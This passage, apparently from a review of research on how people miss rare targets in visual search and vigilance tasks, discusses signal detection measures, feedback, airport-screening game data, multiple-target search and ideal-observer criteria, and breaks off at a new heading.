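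Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. But if people had become more willing to answer "present", their misses should have fallen too. An L also seems unlikely to be seen as a borderline T. Some people may have doubted their long run of "absent" answers and occasionally guessed "present", which would add many false alarms but prevent few misses.

Other searches without feedback have produced a large low-prevalence effect. The Kyoto students who had keys for both answers received no feedback but still missed far more Ts when Ts were rare. Targets were much rarer in their experiment than in Cox's, which may account for some of the difference. The students may also have stopped searching too early, which requires no judgment about a borderline item. In Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe's 2009 experiments, people searching simulated baggage without trial-level feedback also missed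 targets more often when they were rare, although the effect was smaller than in a very similar 2007 experiment that provided feedback.

### Reviewers who seldom learn about their misses

Most working reviewers get far less feedback than laboratory observers. Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with continuous feedback may overestimate the low-prevalence effect for these reviewers, and their pooled comparison supports this. In the driving experiments, rarity raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points with full feedback and only three without it. An experiment with feedback on every trial therefore probably overestimates the miss rate of a reviewer who judges ambiguous cases, does not know how rare targets are and never hears about errors.

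However, few professionals know that little about the base rate, since they bring experience from their work even to laboratory tasks without feedback. In a 2021 study by Trueblood and colleagues, novices and experts who received no feedback became stricter when the researchers told them that blast cells were rare. The professionals in the 2025 experiment were already conservative before they received any feedback, with a c of 0.37 at 50% prevalence, perhaps because their work had led them to expect few blast cells.

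Reviewers may also keep a criterion that no longer suits their cases. When people in the blast-cell experiment went from a block with feedback and 20% prevalence to one without feedback and 50% prevalence, they kept a strict criterion for all 120 images. A doctor who moves from a clinic where a disease is rare to one where it is common might do the same. Training could have a similar effect, since it usually comes with feedback and often includes many more targets than the job does. Wolfe suggested that the prevalence used in training might have lasting effects on the criterion, but his study did not follow anyone from training into work.

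Feedback at work can also be one-sided. Wolfe notes that airport screeners may learn whether some of their "present" answers were right, because somebody opens the bag, but probably hear nothing about the weapons they let through. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, five of which contain a target, finds four of the five and makes false alarms on 5% of the rest. About 50 of the reviewer's 54 "present" answers would be wrong, and the reviewer would not hear about the miss. If people try to reduce the errors they hear about, one-sided feedback could make them at least as reluctant to answer "present" as full feedback does, and the laboratory figures would then not be too high. The driving experiments tested the reverse, telling people only about their misses.

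## Rare signals in vigilance experiments

Psychologists had been studying people's failure to notice rare events for more than half a century before the 2005 tool search. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it up.

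Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, simulated a radar display. People watched a pointer like a clock hand that moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15.

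In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Varying how often the signal comes

A vigilance task presents a stream of events, such as steps of a pointer or flashes of light, and a few of them are signals. Signal probability, the share of events that are signals, is the same as target prevalence. It differs from the number of signals per minute. One signal a minute among 30 events gives a probability of 3.3%, while one signal a minute among 15 events gives 6.7%. People also miss more signals when events come faster, even when the probability stays the same.

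In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) tested separate groups at signal probabilities of 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% and 36%. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds for 40 minutes, and the signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others, so the rarest condition contained about 24 signals and the most common about 430. People detected a larger share of the signals when signals were more probable, but also made more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that probability affected people's criterion for reporting a signal and had little effect on their ability to tell signals from other events.

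They measured the criterion with β, which many older studies use instead of c. β is the height of the target curve at the observer's cut-off divided by the height of the curve for empty cases at the same point. When the two curves have equal width, β = e^(d′ × c), so β is 1 when c is zero and rises as the observer becomes stricter. Klein and Feltmate write that people in this experiment became more conservative when signals were more probable, but that must be a slip, because detections and false alarms both rose.

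Time on the task had a smaller effect. Over the 40 minutes, people became slightly stricter, particularly in the groups with few signals, while d′ stayed about the same.

In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory had reached a similar conclusion about time on watch. Their observers saw a flash every 3.5 seconds and had to pick out slightly brighter ones. These came between about one and 3.5 times a minute, or on roughly 6% to 20% of flashes. After every flash, observers answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. The confidence ratings gave more information than a single key for "signal", because a doubtful "yes" and a confident "yes" correspond to two different cut-offs on the same evidence. As the watch went on, observers became more reluctant to report signals they were unsure about, but d′ did not fall.

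### Expectations formed in practice

People usually practice before a vigilance experiment, and the practice may contain far more signals than the test. In experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley (1964, 1967) and several later ones, people who had practiced with a high signal probability did better in the test than people who had practiced with a low one, whether signals in the test were common or rare. The skin-lesion study found a similar carry-over after blocks with feedback.

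Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore come from learning the true rate of signals. Observers who expect many signals start with a liberal criterion and become stricter as few arrive. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this idea. Observers at first reported more signals than there were, and their reports then fell towards the actual number, a pattern known as probability matching.

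The following hypothetical observer has a constant d′ of 2.5 and watches 1,000 events, of which 20 are signals.

| | Reports | Signals detected | False alarms | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports twice as many signals as there are | 40 | 14 (71%) | 26 | 0.7 |
| Reports as many signals as there are | 20 | 11 (56%) | 9 | 1.1 |

Moving from the first row to the second would look like a vigilance decrement of 15 percentage points, although the observer sees the signals as well as before. However, learning the signal rate cannot easily explain why a half-hour break or a telephone call restored performance in Mackworth's experiments, because a break does not teach people that signals are more common than they had thought.

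### How watching differs from searching

In most vigilance experiments, the signal is brief and there is nothing to search. An observer who looks away during a double step of the pointer cannot go back and check. In an ordinary search, the display stays until the person answers, so a person who misses the target has usually stopped looking too soon or misjudged it. Searchers also answer "absent" when they find no target, whereas people on watch usually press a key only for a signal.

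The vigilance decrement is a change over time at one signal probability, whereas the low-prevalence effect is a difference between probabilities. The low-prevalence effect does not require fatigue, since in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment the criterion followed prevalence both when it fell and when it rose again.

Feedback also seems to affect vigilance and search differently. Telling people how they were doing reduced Mackworth's decrement, but feedback after each trial makes the criterion shift larger in search. These results may be compatible, because feedback could keep people attentive through a watch and also teach them that signals are rare.

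Despite these differences, rarity affects answers in much the same way in vigilance and search tasks. When signals or targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, make fewer false alarms on the remaining events, and generally show a large change in criterion with little change in d′. This makes it less likely that the low-prevalence effect depends on anything specific to searching a still picture.

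### Searching a display that never ends

Lifeguards and people who monitor security cameras have to search and keep watch at the same time. Four online experiments with students in Hong Kong, published in 2022, combined these two tasks.

In the first experiment, people watched 35 colored disks that changed color continuously. The target was a disk that turned a particular green for two seconds. Each person did one 15-minute session with 60 targets and another with 10. The miss rate was about seven percentage points higher in the session with 10 targets, and people responded more slowly to the targets they found. The order of the sessions made no reliable difference.

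The fourth experiment tested whether people become less alert when there is little to find. Students looked for vertical bars among rotating ones, with either 42 or seven targets in seven minutes. They also pressed a key whenever the whole screen dimmed for a twentieth of a second. When targets were rare, the miss rate for the bars rose by about eight percentage points, but there was no reliable effect on how often or how fast students noticed the dimming. The researchers concluded that a low target rate does not reduce general alertness.

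That conclusion is tentative. Each session contained only seven flashes, the analysis included about 25 people, and the statistical evidence for no difference in flash detection was weak. A change of the whole screen may be obvious enough for even a drowsy person to notice. The sessions were also shorter than those in most vigilance experiments, so people might still lose alertness over a longer watch.

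The researchers attributed the effect to how people judge items they have found, rather than to the search itself. They relied on response times, which rose by about the same amount for rare and common targets when there were 12 bars instead of four. The evidence from misses was less clear, because rarity increased them more with 12 bars than with four. The researchers explained this by the low miss rates with four bars (9% for rare targets and 6% for common ones), which left little room for a difference. But one would also expect this pattern if people sometimes failed to check a rare target before it disappeared.

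Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, used a target that people could recognize only by watching it over time. Between 8 and 20 gray disks faded in and out at different moments, and the target was a disk that stayed faint for longer than usual. People pressed a key and then showed where the target was. The probability of a target was 25% for some groups and 75% for others, and people again missed more of them at 25%. The study is a conference abstract without detailed figures, and 25% is far above the prevalence in most screening work.

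Borrowing a practice from lifeguards, Paavola and Moore also asked half the participants to report a red circle that flashed occasionally. The extra task narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

#### Counting false alarms without trials

A continuous display has no natural false-alarm rate, because there is no way to count how many times the observer correctly did nothing. In the early 1960s, Jane Mackworth and Taylor dealt with this by allowing people to respond only at the end of each five-second interval. The signal lasted 0.2 seconds. They calculated a false-alarm rate by dividing the number of false reports by the number of intervals without a signal (Jane Mackworth, 1965).

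The choice of interval length can change d′ a great deal. Suppose an observer finds 90% of 60 targets in a 15-minute session and makes four false alarms, and each target occupies one interval. Five-second intervals leave 120 empty, for a false-alarm rate of 3.3% and a d′ of 3.1. One-second intervals leave 840 empty, for a rate of 0.5% and a d′ of 3.9. The amount of empty time also matters in the 2022 experiments, which found no effect of target frequency on false alarms but compared counts, not rates. A session with ten targets has more empty time than one with 60, so equal counts mean a somewhat lower false-alarm rate when targets are rare.

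### Why detection falls during a watch

Researchers still disagree about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or lapses of attention. In 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell as people watched for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks that demand difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate consider this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found the loss at several levels of difficulty, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks fell in the middle of that range.

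Parasuraman proposed a more specific rule in 1979. He distinguished tasks that present everything needed for the judgment at once from tasks that require people to compare each event with a remembered standard. In his first experiment, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which requires no remembered standard, or for a tone slightly louder than the others, which does. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Detections and false alarms fell in all four combinations, but d′ fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came fast.

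In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. It fell even in slow tasks that did not require observers to remember a standard, where Parasuraman's rule predicts no loss, although only eight conditions were of this type.

#### Too few false alarms

Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When false alarms are already near zero, a stricter criterion can reduce detections but can hardly reduce false alarms, so calculated sensitivity falls. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same argument in *Beyond detection rate*.

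Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 throughout a watch but becomes stricter, with c rising from 0.5 in the first half to 1.0 in the second. The detection rate falls from 93% to 84%. If the observer sees 100 non-signal events in each half and makes no false alarms, the 1/(2N) correction sets the false-alarm rate to 0.5% in both halves. The calculated d′ then drops from 4.1 to 3.6, although the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

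To test their objection, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words that named four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which named animals without four legs and were as common as the targets. When the researchers included responses to every word, sensitivity appeared to fall during the task. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature. In Klein and Feltmate's view, poor measurement can make sensitivity appear to fall, but this does not justify dismissing the loss in every vigilance task.

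In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people to watch a stream of images, most of which lasted 0.8 seconds, and report those that lasted 1.2 seconds. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images. Over time, sensitivity (d′) fell and the criterion rose. Sensitivity was higher when targets were more common, unlike in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. But Skinner and Giesbrecht note that people make few false alarms in this task, so the fall in d′ could be partly an artifact.

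#### Lapses

In 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested that people sometimes stop attending to the display. Suppose an observer who detects 90% of signals and makes false alarms on 2% of other events stops attending to a fifth of all events. The detection rate drops to 72% and the false-alarm rate to 1.6%. The calculated d′ falls from 3.3 to 2.7 and c rises from 0.4 to 0.8, as if the observer had become less sensitive and stricter about reporting signals.

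Varying the strength of the signal helps separate the three explanations. An observer who has become stricter needs a stronger signal before reporting it, but still reports the strongest ones. An observer who has become less sensitive detects more signals as they get stronger, but the improvement is more gradual. An observer who has lapsed misses even obvious signals. Klein and Feltmate describe one study that fitted curves of detection against signal strength and found evidence for all three changes over a watch. When other researchers applied the method to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, they found evidence of lapses instead.

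Lapses are a weaker explanation for the low-prevalence effect. In the second of the 2022 experiments, people watched for a green bar and a vertical bar in the same display, and one target appeared six times as often as the other. People missed the rarer target about 12 percentage points more often, although random lapses should affect both equally.

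## Extremely rare items and rare types among common ones

Laboratory experiments seldom go below 1% prevalence because they would need too many trials. The 2005 experiment needed 2,000 trials to show each person 20 targets at 1%. At 0.1% it would have needed 20,000, which would take about 19 hours per person at the pace of Fleck and Mitroff's tool search. A thousand people could instead do 20 trials each and see 20 targets between them, but none of them would do enough trials to learn that targets are rare.

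### A phone game with 78 prohibited items

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players act as airport security screeners. Simulated X-ray images of bags move along a conveyor belt, and players tap on any prohibited item they see.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* summarizes results from a game in which players searched for 78 prohibited items, including scissors, water bottles, guns and sticks of dynamite. Thirty of the items were ultra-rare, appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

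Wired's *Study* reports a data set of 20 million searches between December 2012 and March 2013, while the Association for Psychological Science gives about 200 million. Even with 20 million searches, an item in 0.1% of bags would have appeared about 20,000 times, so luck had almost no influence on its detection rate.

Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relation between frequency and detection:

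detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the logarithm by one, so it lowers the detection rate by the same amount, b percentage points. The adjusted R² was .92, so the formula accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates, after a small correction for its number of terms.

For example, suppose the ultra-rare items appeared in 0.1% of bags on average and the common ones in 2%. Then b would be about 50 percentage points, and halving an item's frequency would lower detection by about 15 points. The drop would be the same whether the frequency fell from 2% to 1%, which is ten fewer appearances per 1,000 bags, or from 0.2% to 0.1%, which is one fewer. With these numbers, the line would reach 100% detection at a frequency of about 3% and zero at about 0.03%. Detection cannot go above 100% or below zero, so a logarithmic relation can hold only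 over a limited range.

### Did frequency cause the misses?

Mitroff and Biggs did not assign frequencies to items at random, so the rare items may have differed from the common ones in other ways. Some may have been smaller, fainter, easier to confuse with ordinary objects, or less typical of what people think of as prohibited. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* cites research in which people missed atypical members of a category more often than typical ones. O'Donnell and Wyble's students missed rare gas cans much more often than rare knives.

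However, differences in appearance unrelated to frequency would have scattered the detection rates around the curve, but the curve fits them closely (R² = .92). Appearance could have produced the curve only if rarer items were also consistently harder to see.

Practice is a more serious problem, because players get less of it with rarer items. If an item appears in 0.1% of bags, about 61% of players will not have seen it in their first 500 bags. An item that appears in 2% of bags will have appeared about ten times. Players may therefore miss a rare item because they haven't learned what it looks like, rather than because they don't expect it, whereas people in the 2005 tool search already knew what a hammer looked like. These two explanations are hard to separate using the game data. Lack of practice should be less of a problem for a professional screener who has studied pictures of every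 prohibited item.

The players also chose to play, and nobody supervised them. They could play in noisy or distracting places, as Callahan-Flintoft, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*. The data identify devices rather than people, so several people may have shared one device. These problems probably lowered detection of all items, but they do not explain why players found common items so much more often.

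The game's incentives may have increased the difference. Players earned bonus points by swiping a bag along the belt to get to the next one sooner, which encouraged them to stop searching early. They also received feedback after every bag, which Caruso and colleagues linked to a larger criterion shift. Players who missed a bomb lost only points, whereas a miss in real screening can lead to deaths. The 27% figure therefore should not be taken as an estimate of how often professional screeners miss very rare items.

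Players had to tap on the item itself, which was an advantage over many laboratory tasks because a player who merely guessed that a bag held something prohibited would usually not get credit for a hit. But a tap on a harmless object did not reveal which prohibited item the player thought they saw. As in Hout and colleagues' experiments, the detection rates therefore cannot show whether players became stricter about reporting rare items or worse at recognizing them.

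Mitroff suggested that players had adjusted to how often each item appeared and gave low priority to the rare ones. According to Medical Xpress (2013), he thought it reasonable not to waste energy looking for things that seldom appear, although a searcher still wants to find some of them. He also said his group had replicated the effect several times. If those replications used the same game, they show that the result is not a fluke, but the problems of appearance and practice remain.

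### Later studies of the game

Researchers have since used the game to study how recent experience affects search. Kramer, Cox and colleagues (2022), in *A Precise Quantification of How Prior Experience Informs Current Behavior*, analyzed a very large data set from a search task and a categorization task. People performed more efficiently when the current trial resembled what they had seen before, even when the resemblance was in distracting features they probably did not attend to. A rare item resembles little that a player has seen recently, so the ultra-rare-item effect may be an extreme case of this pattern.

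Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues analyzed ten bags per player, either the last ten of the practice levels or the first ten of the next level. They used the first nine bags to predict how long the player took on the tenth, and included only players who got the tenth bag right. Each analysis included between about 196,000 and 506,000 players.

Players found a target in the tenth bag faster, and took longer to clear a tenth bag without one, when more of the first nine bags had contained targets. Between the lowest and highest levels of exposure, they became about 65 milliseconds faster at finding a target and about 145 milliseconds slower at clearing a bag without one. If exposure ranged from no targets to nine, that is a slowdown of about 1.5 milliseconds for each percentage point of recent prevalence, and a narrower range would make the slope steeper. Ishibashi and colleagues had found a slope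 of about 2.8 milliseconds in their letter search but no reliable effect in their much smaller baggage search. The game data suggest that the last few bags do have a small effect.

Players also cleared an empty bag sooner if they had seen more bags of the same type, such as briefcases or purses, although a bag's type did not predict whether it held a target. This effect was larger when players had seen few targets. Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to track background details when they have less useful information.

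These analyses measured response times on correct trials, so they do not show how recent experience affects misses. They also counted how many targets of any kind a player had seen, not how often each item had appeared.

Researchers can use the same game under better control, but they lose the large dataset that makes it suitable for studying rare items. In *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*, players searched 72 bags, about half of which contained one of 20 possible items, so each item appeared less than twice per player on average.

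### Rare targets and rare types of target

A target can be rare because targets of every kind are rare, as in the 2005 tool search, or because its type is rare while targets as a whole are common. The second case occurs in at least the early levels of Airport Scanner, where Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues report that about 57% to 62% of bags contained a prohibited item.

The ultra-rare-item effect is not simply the low-prevalence effect measured below 1%, because players found targets often and so had no long runs of empty bags to make them give up early or swipe out of habit. In real screening, targets can be rare overall, with some types rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of possible cancer. The game does not show how often people would miss items as rare as the game's rarest if nearly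 every other bag were empty.

#### Experiments with more than one type of target

The idea that people handle rare types less well predates research on the low-prevalence effect. In 1964, LaBerge and Tweedy asked people to press one key for a red or blue rectangle and another for a green one. Half of the rectangles were red or blue, and the researchers varied which of those two colors was more common. People responded differently to red and blue depending on how often each appeared, even though both required the same key.

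Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect on misses in a second experiment in 2005. Three types of target appeared on 44%, 10% and 1% of trials, and half of all trials had at least one target. Observers missed 11% of targets of the most common type, 25% of the middle type and 52% of the rarest.

In *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010), eighteen students searched X-ray images of objects from luggage for metal weapons (guns and knives) and homemade bombs. Half of the trials contained a target. One group saw weapons on 45% of trials and bombs on 5%, a second group saw the reverse, and a third saw each on 25%.

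Students missed more weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common. The effect on missed bombs was not significant (p = .25), but each group had only six students. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, the effect was significant for both types. The overall criterion did not differ between groups, as we would expect if students became stricter about one type and more lenient about the other. Godwin and colleagues therefore proposed that people have a separate criterion for each type of target.

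Students still looked for the rare type. When there was no target, they took longer to answer "absent" in the search for both types than in a search for one, even when one of the two types was rare. They were less accurate when they searched for both types, with an average d′ of 1.8, compared with 2.4 for weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that when people search for several targets at once, detection of each target increases in steps with its prevalence. This fits Mitroff and Biggs's finding that detection falls gradually as targets become rarer, rather than dropping sharply below some threshold.

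#### Looking for particular objects and whole categories

Radiologists sometimes miss a disease because they are looking for a different one. A doctor who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia may correctly find none but overlook signs of lung cancer, which radiologists would call an incidental finding. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) designed a laboratory version of this problem in *How did I miss that?* using hybrid search, in which people look for any of several memorized targets.

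Observers memorized three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. They then searched displays of photographs, half of which contained a target. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the mix of targets. When 80% of the targets were specific objects and 20% came from the categories, 12 observers missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets.

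The observers also missed more category targets when both kinds were equally common, so rarity alone does not explain that difference. The table groups miss rates by how often each kind of target appeared. When one kind appeared on 40% of trials, the other appeared on 10%.

| Share of trials with this kind of target | Misses, specific objects | Misses, categories |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% |
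| 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of prevalence for one type of target. Rarity multiplied the miss rate by 3.4 for specific objects and 2.7 for categories. On the z scale used to calculate d′ and c, the hit rate fell by about 0.7 for objects and 0.8 for categories, so rarity had a similar effect on both. By the same measure, a little over half of the difference between the 5% and 37.5% miss rates came from rarity, and the rest came from categories being harder to search for.

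Categories may also be harder partly because each item in them is rare. A specific object was the same every time, but each category had 50 different images, so people seldom saw the same mask or chair twice even when the category was common. Godwin and colleagues' 2015 experiment with colored Ts suggested that people recognize a target more easily when they have recently seen it, and this would help less with category targets.

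In a third experiment, a display could contain two targets, and observers clicked on every target they found. When a display had one specific object and one category target, they missed only the category target 34.8% of the time and only the specific object 2.1% of the time. They found both in about 61.6% of these displays, close to the 61.4% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. So stopping the search after finding a common target does not explain why observers missed the rarer kind.

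However, when a display held two category targets, observers found both 57% of the time, compared with an expected 42.3%. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding one of these rarer targets reminded observers to look for another.

#### Do common targets help people find a rare one?

People may find more of a rare type of target when targets overall become more common, because they are more willing to answer "present". Peltier, Guillory and colleagues tested this in *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli* (2025), using 25 letter-like shapes that moved around the screen for seven seconds. Twelve people looked only for a T, which appeared on 10% of trials. Another 18 looked for the same T and also for an L, which appeared on 40%.

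People found 44% of the Ts when they were also looking for Ls, compared with 25% when they were not. But they made false alarms on 31% of empty displays instead of 12%, and d′ did not change significantly (0.52 with two targets and 0.77 with one).

Extra guesses could explain most of the improvement. Suppose people who also looked for Ls saw the Ts no better than the others, but pressed the key on 22% of the displays where the others would not have. Their false alarm rate would be 31% instead of 12%, and their hit rate 41% instead of 25%, close to the 44% observed. Because both letters shared one key, some hits may also have come from people who mistook another shape for an L and never noticed the T.

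## Whether missing rare targets is the best response to base rates

When nearly every bag is harmless, a shape that looks a little like a knife is probably something else. A screener who dismisses such shapes will miss some knives but will usually be right, so the low-prevalence effect might be a sensible response to base rates. Signal detection theory provides a way to check this by giving the criterion of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible decisions from imperfect evidence.

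### The ideal criterion

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a display points to a target. If the ratio is 10, the evidence is ten times as likely to come from a display with a target as from an empty one. The ideal observer answers "present" when the ratio exceeds a cut-off, β*:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

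In the first bracket, p is the prevalence, so (1 − p)/p is the odds against a target before the observer looks. These odds are 1 to 1 at 50% prevalence and 49 to 1 at 2%. At 2% prevalence, a display with a likelihood ratio of 10 lowers the odds against a target to 4.9 to 1. A target is then only 17% likely, so "absent" is the right answer about five times out of six.

The second bracket compares how much better it is to be right than wrong on the two kinds of display. On an empty display, a correct answer earns the value of a correct rejection and avoids the cost of a false alarm, so the numerator adds the two. The denominator is the corresponding sum for a display with a target. If the numerator and denominator are equal, the bracket is 1 and the rule produces the fewest errors.

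With two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance x above the midpoint is d′ × x. The ideal criterion is therefore:

c* = ln β* / d′

Prevalence matters less when the observer's sensitivity is higher, because the evidence alone is enough to decide more cases. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain that prevalence and payoffs have additive effects on the ideal criterion, since taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

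The observers in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search had a d′ of 3.73 at 2% prevalence. With equal payoffs, β* is 49, ln β* is 3.89 and c* is 1.04. If displays with a tool matter ten times as much as empty ones, β* falls to 4.9 and c* to 0.43. If they matter 49 times as much, β* is 1 and c* is 0, the same as with equal payoffs at 50% prevalence. The table shows the errors each criterion would produce in 1,000 displays, 20 of which contain a tool.

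| Criterion | c | Miss rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal if tools matter 49 times as much | 0 | 3% | 0.6 | 30.5 |
| Ideal if tools matter ten times as much | 0.43 | 8% | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Ideal if payoffs are equal | 1.04 | 21% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| What the observers did | 1.37 | 31% | 6.2 | 0.6 |

Even an ideal observer would miss a fifth of the tools if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. By that standard the real observers did well, making 6.8 errors compared with the ideal observer's 5.9. But if each miss counted as ten false alarms, their errors would have added up to 63 points, compared with 26 for the ideal observer.

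An ideal observer can also miss more than 99.9% of targets. This happens with a d′ of 1, equal payoffs and 2% prevalence, where c* is 3.9 and the best policy is to answer "absent" almost every time.

### How far real searchers are from the ideal

When prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, Fleck and Mitroff's observers raised their criterion by 0.78, about three-quarters of the ideal shift of 1.04. Their criterion was still stricter than ideal at 2% because it had already been too strict at 50%.

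The next table applies the same calculation to other experiments. It uses group averages and assumes equal payoffs, so the ideal at 50% prevalence is always 0.

| Search | c at 50% | c when targets were rare | Ideal c when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools at 2%, Fleck and Mitroff | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| Harder search at 10%, Peltier and Becker | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| Road hazards at 4%, feedback after every clip | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
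| Road hazards at 4%, no feedback | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.46 |

All four groups adjusted too little, and where they started determined whether they ended up too strict or too lenient. People searching for tools or letters seldom report a target that isn't there, even when half the displays have one, so they begin with a strict criterion. The drivers started closer to neutral and stayed more lenient than the ideal when hazards were rare.

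The tool searchers' shift would have been about right for a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5%, but prevalence fell to 2%. They can't simply have been unaware of the true rate, because the experimenters announced it on the screen.

### Why people adjust too little

Psychologists knew about this under-adjustment long before the 2005 tool search. They call it "conservatism", which is confusing because a conservative criterion is a strict one. Locke and Robinson define conservatism as having a criterion between the neutral point and the ideal. A searcher who doesn't become strict enough therefore shows conservatism, even though their criterion is too liberal.

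People commonly set less extreme criteria than would be optimal in tasks that involve no search. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of several conditions, including ones where expectations or rewards favored one of two answers. In every condition, people's criteria were less extreme than the ones that would have earned them the most.

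*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports another experiment, which varied both the base rates and the contrast of the images. People were further from the ideal when the images were fainter. An ideal observer relies more on the base rate when the evidence is weak, because c* rises as d′ falls, but people did not increase their reliance on it enough. The two groups in the study did not differ in how far they were from the ideal.

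One possible explanation is that people distort probabilities and rewards before they use them. Ackermann and Landy (2015) tested this in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*. They first asked people to choose between gambles with real payouts of up to $50, and used these choices to estimate how each person weighted probabilities and money. The same people then judged which side of a screen a faint pattern had appeared on, while the researchers varied the probability and reward for each side.

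In the weighting function they used, a person's weighted odds are the true odds raised to a power, γ. With a γ of 0.75, odds of 49 to 1 would count as about 18 to 1, which would account for the shift in the tool search. But when Ackermann and Landy calculated the best criterion for each person's own distorted weights, people's actual criteria were still not close to it. The best predictor of a person's criterion was how steeply their subjective gain rose as they moved away from the neutral criterion. People seem to move further when they can see a large gain from the first step.

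*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019) compared two versions of a task, one in which people chose between two answers and one in which they set the cut-off themselves. People adjusted too little to changes in base rates in both versions, and the shortfall was larger when they only chose an answer. Distorted or mistaken probabilities should affect both versions about equally, so they cannot explain the difference. The paper suggested that people choosing an answer may use a poor decision rule such as probability matching, where they give each answer about as often as it is correct.

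Animals do not always under-adjust their criteria. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, rats and pigeons settled on criteria that earned them close to the maximum reward, though the same researchers had earlier found rats whose criteria were less extreme than optimal.

### Changing the payoffs

If searchers respond to payoffs as the formula predicts, a large enough reward for finding rare targets should cancel the effect of prevalence. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona tested this in *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009). They asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often the object appeared and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it.

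In experiments by Navalpakkam and colleagues, people detected fewer targets when targets were rare, but higher rewards for detection restored their performance. They learned the best strategy quickly, and a model that maximized reward accurately predicted their detection rates in every combination of target frequency and reward. The researchers concluded that people search optimally, and that earlier studies had found otherwise because they ignored how people perceive rewards.

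For example, suppose that the value people place on a reward grows only with its square root. If the experimenter makes tools worth 49 times as much as empty displays, people will value them only seven times as much. At 2% prevalence and a d′ of 3.73, their best criterion is then 0.52, not 0. An experimenter who took the money at face value would conclude that they had responded too weakly to the rewards, even though their criterion was best for the rewards as they valued them.

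This argument makes people look more rational, but it also makes the claim that they respond optimally harder to refute, because a researcher can fit the shape of the value curve to their answers. Measuring the curve in a separate task is a stronger test, and when Ackermann and Landy did that, people's criteria were not optimal.

The main result has also not held up in every study. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites contradictory findings by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist. In each of its experiments, 36 people searched for three memorized targets and earned points towards entries in a £25 lottery. Higher rewards for the rarer targets reduced the effect of prevalence but did not remove it. These stakes were too small to show what a large reward would do.

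### When to stop looking

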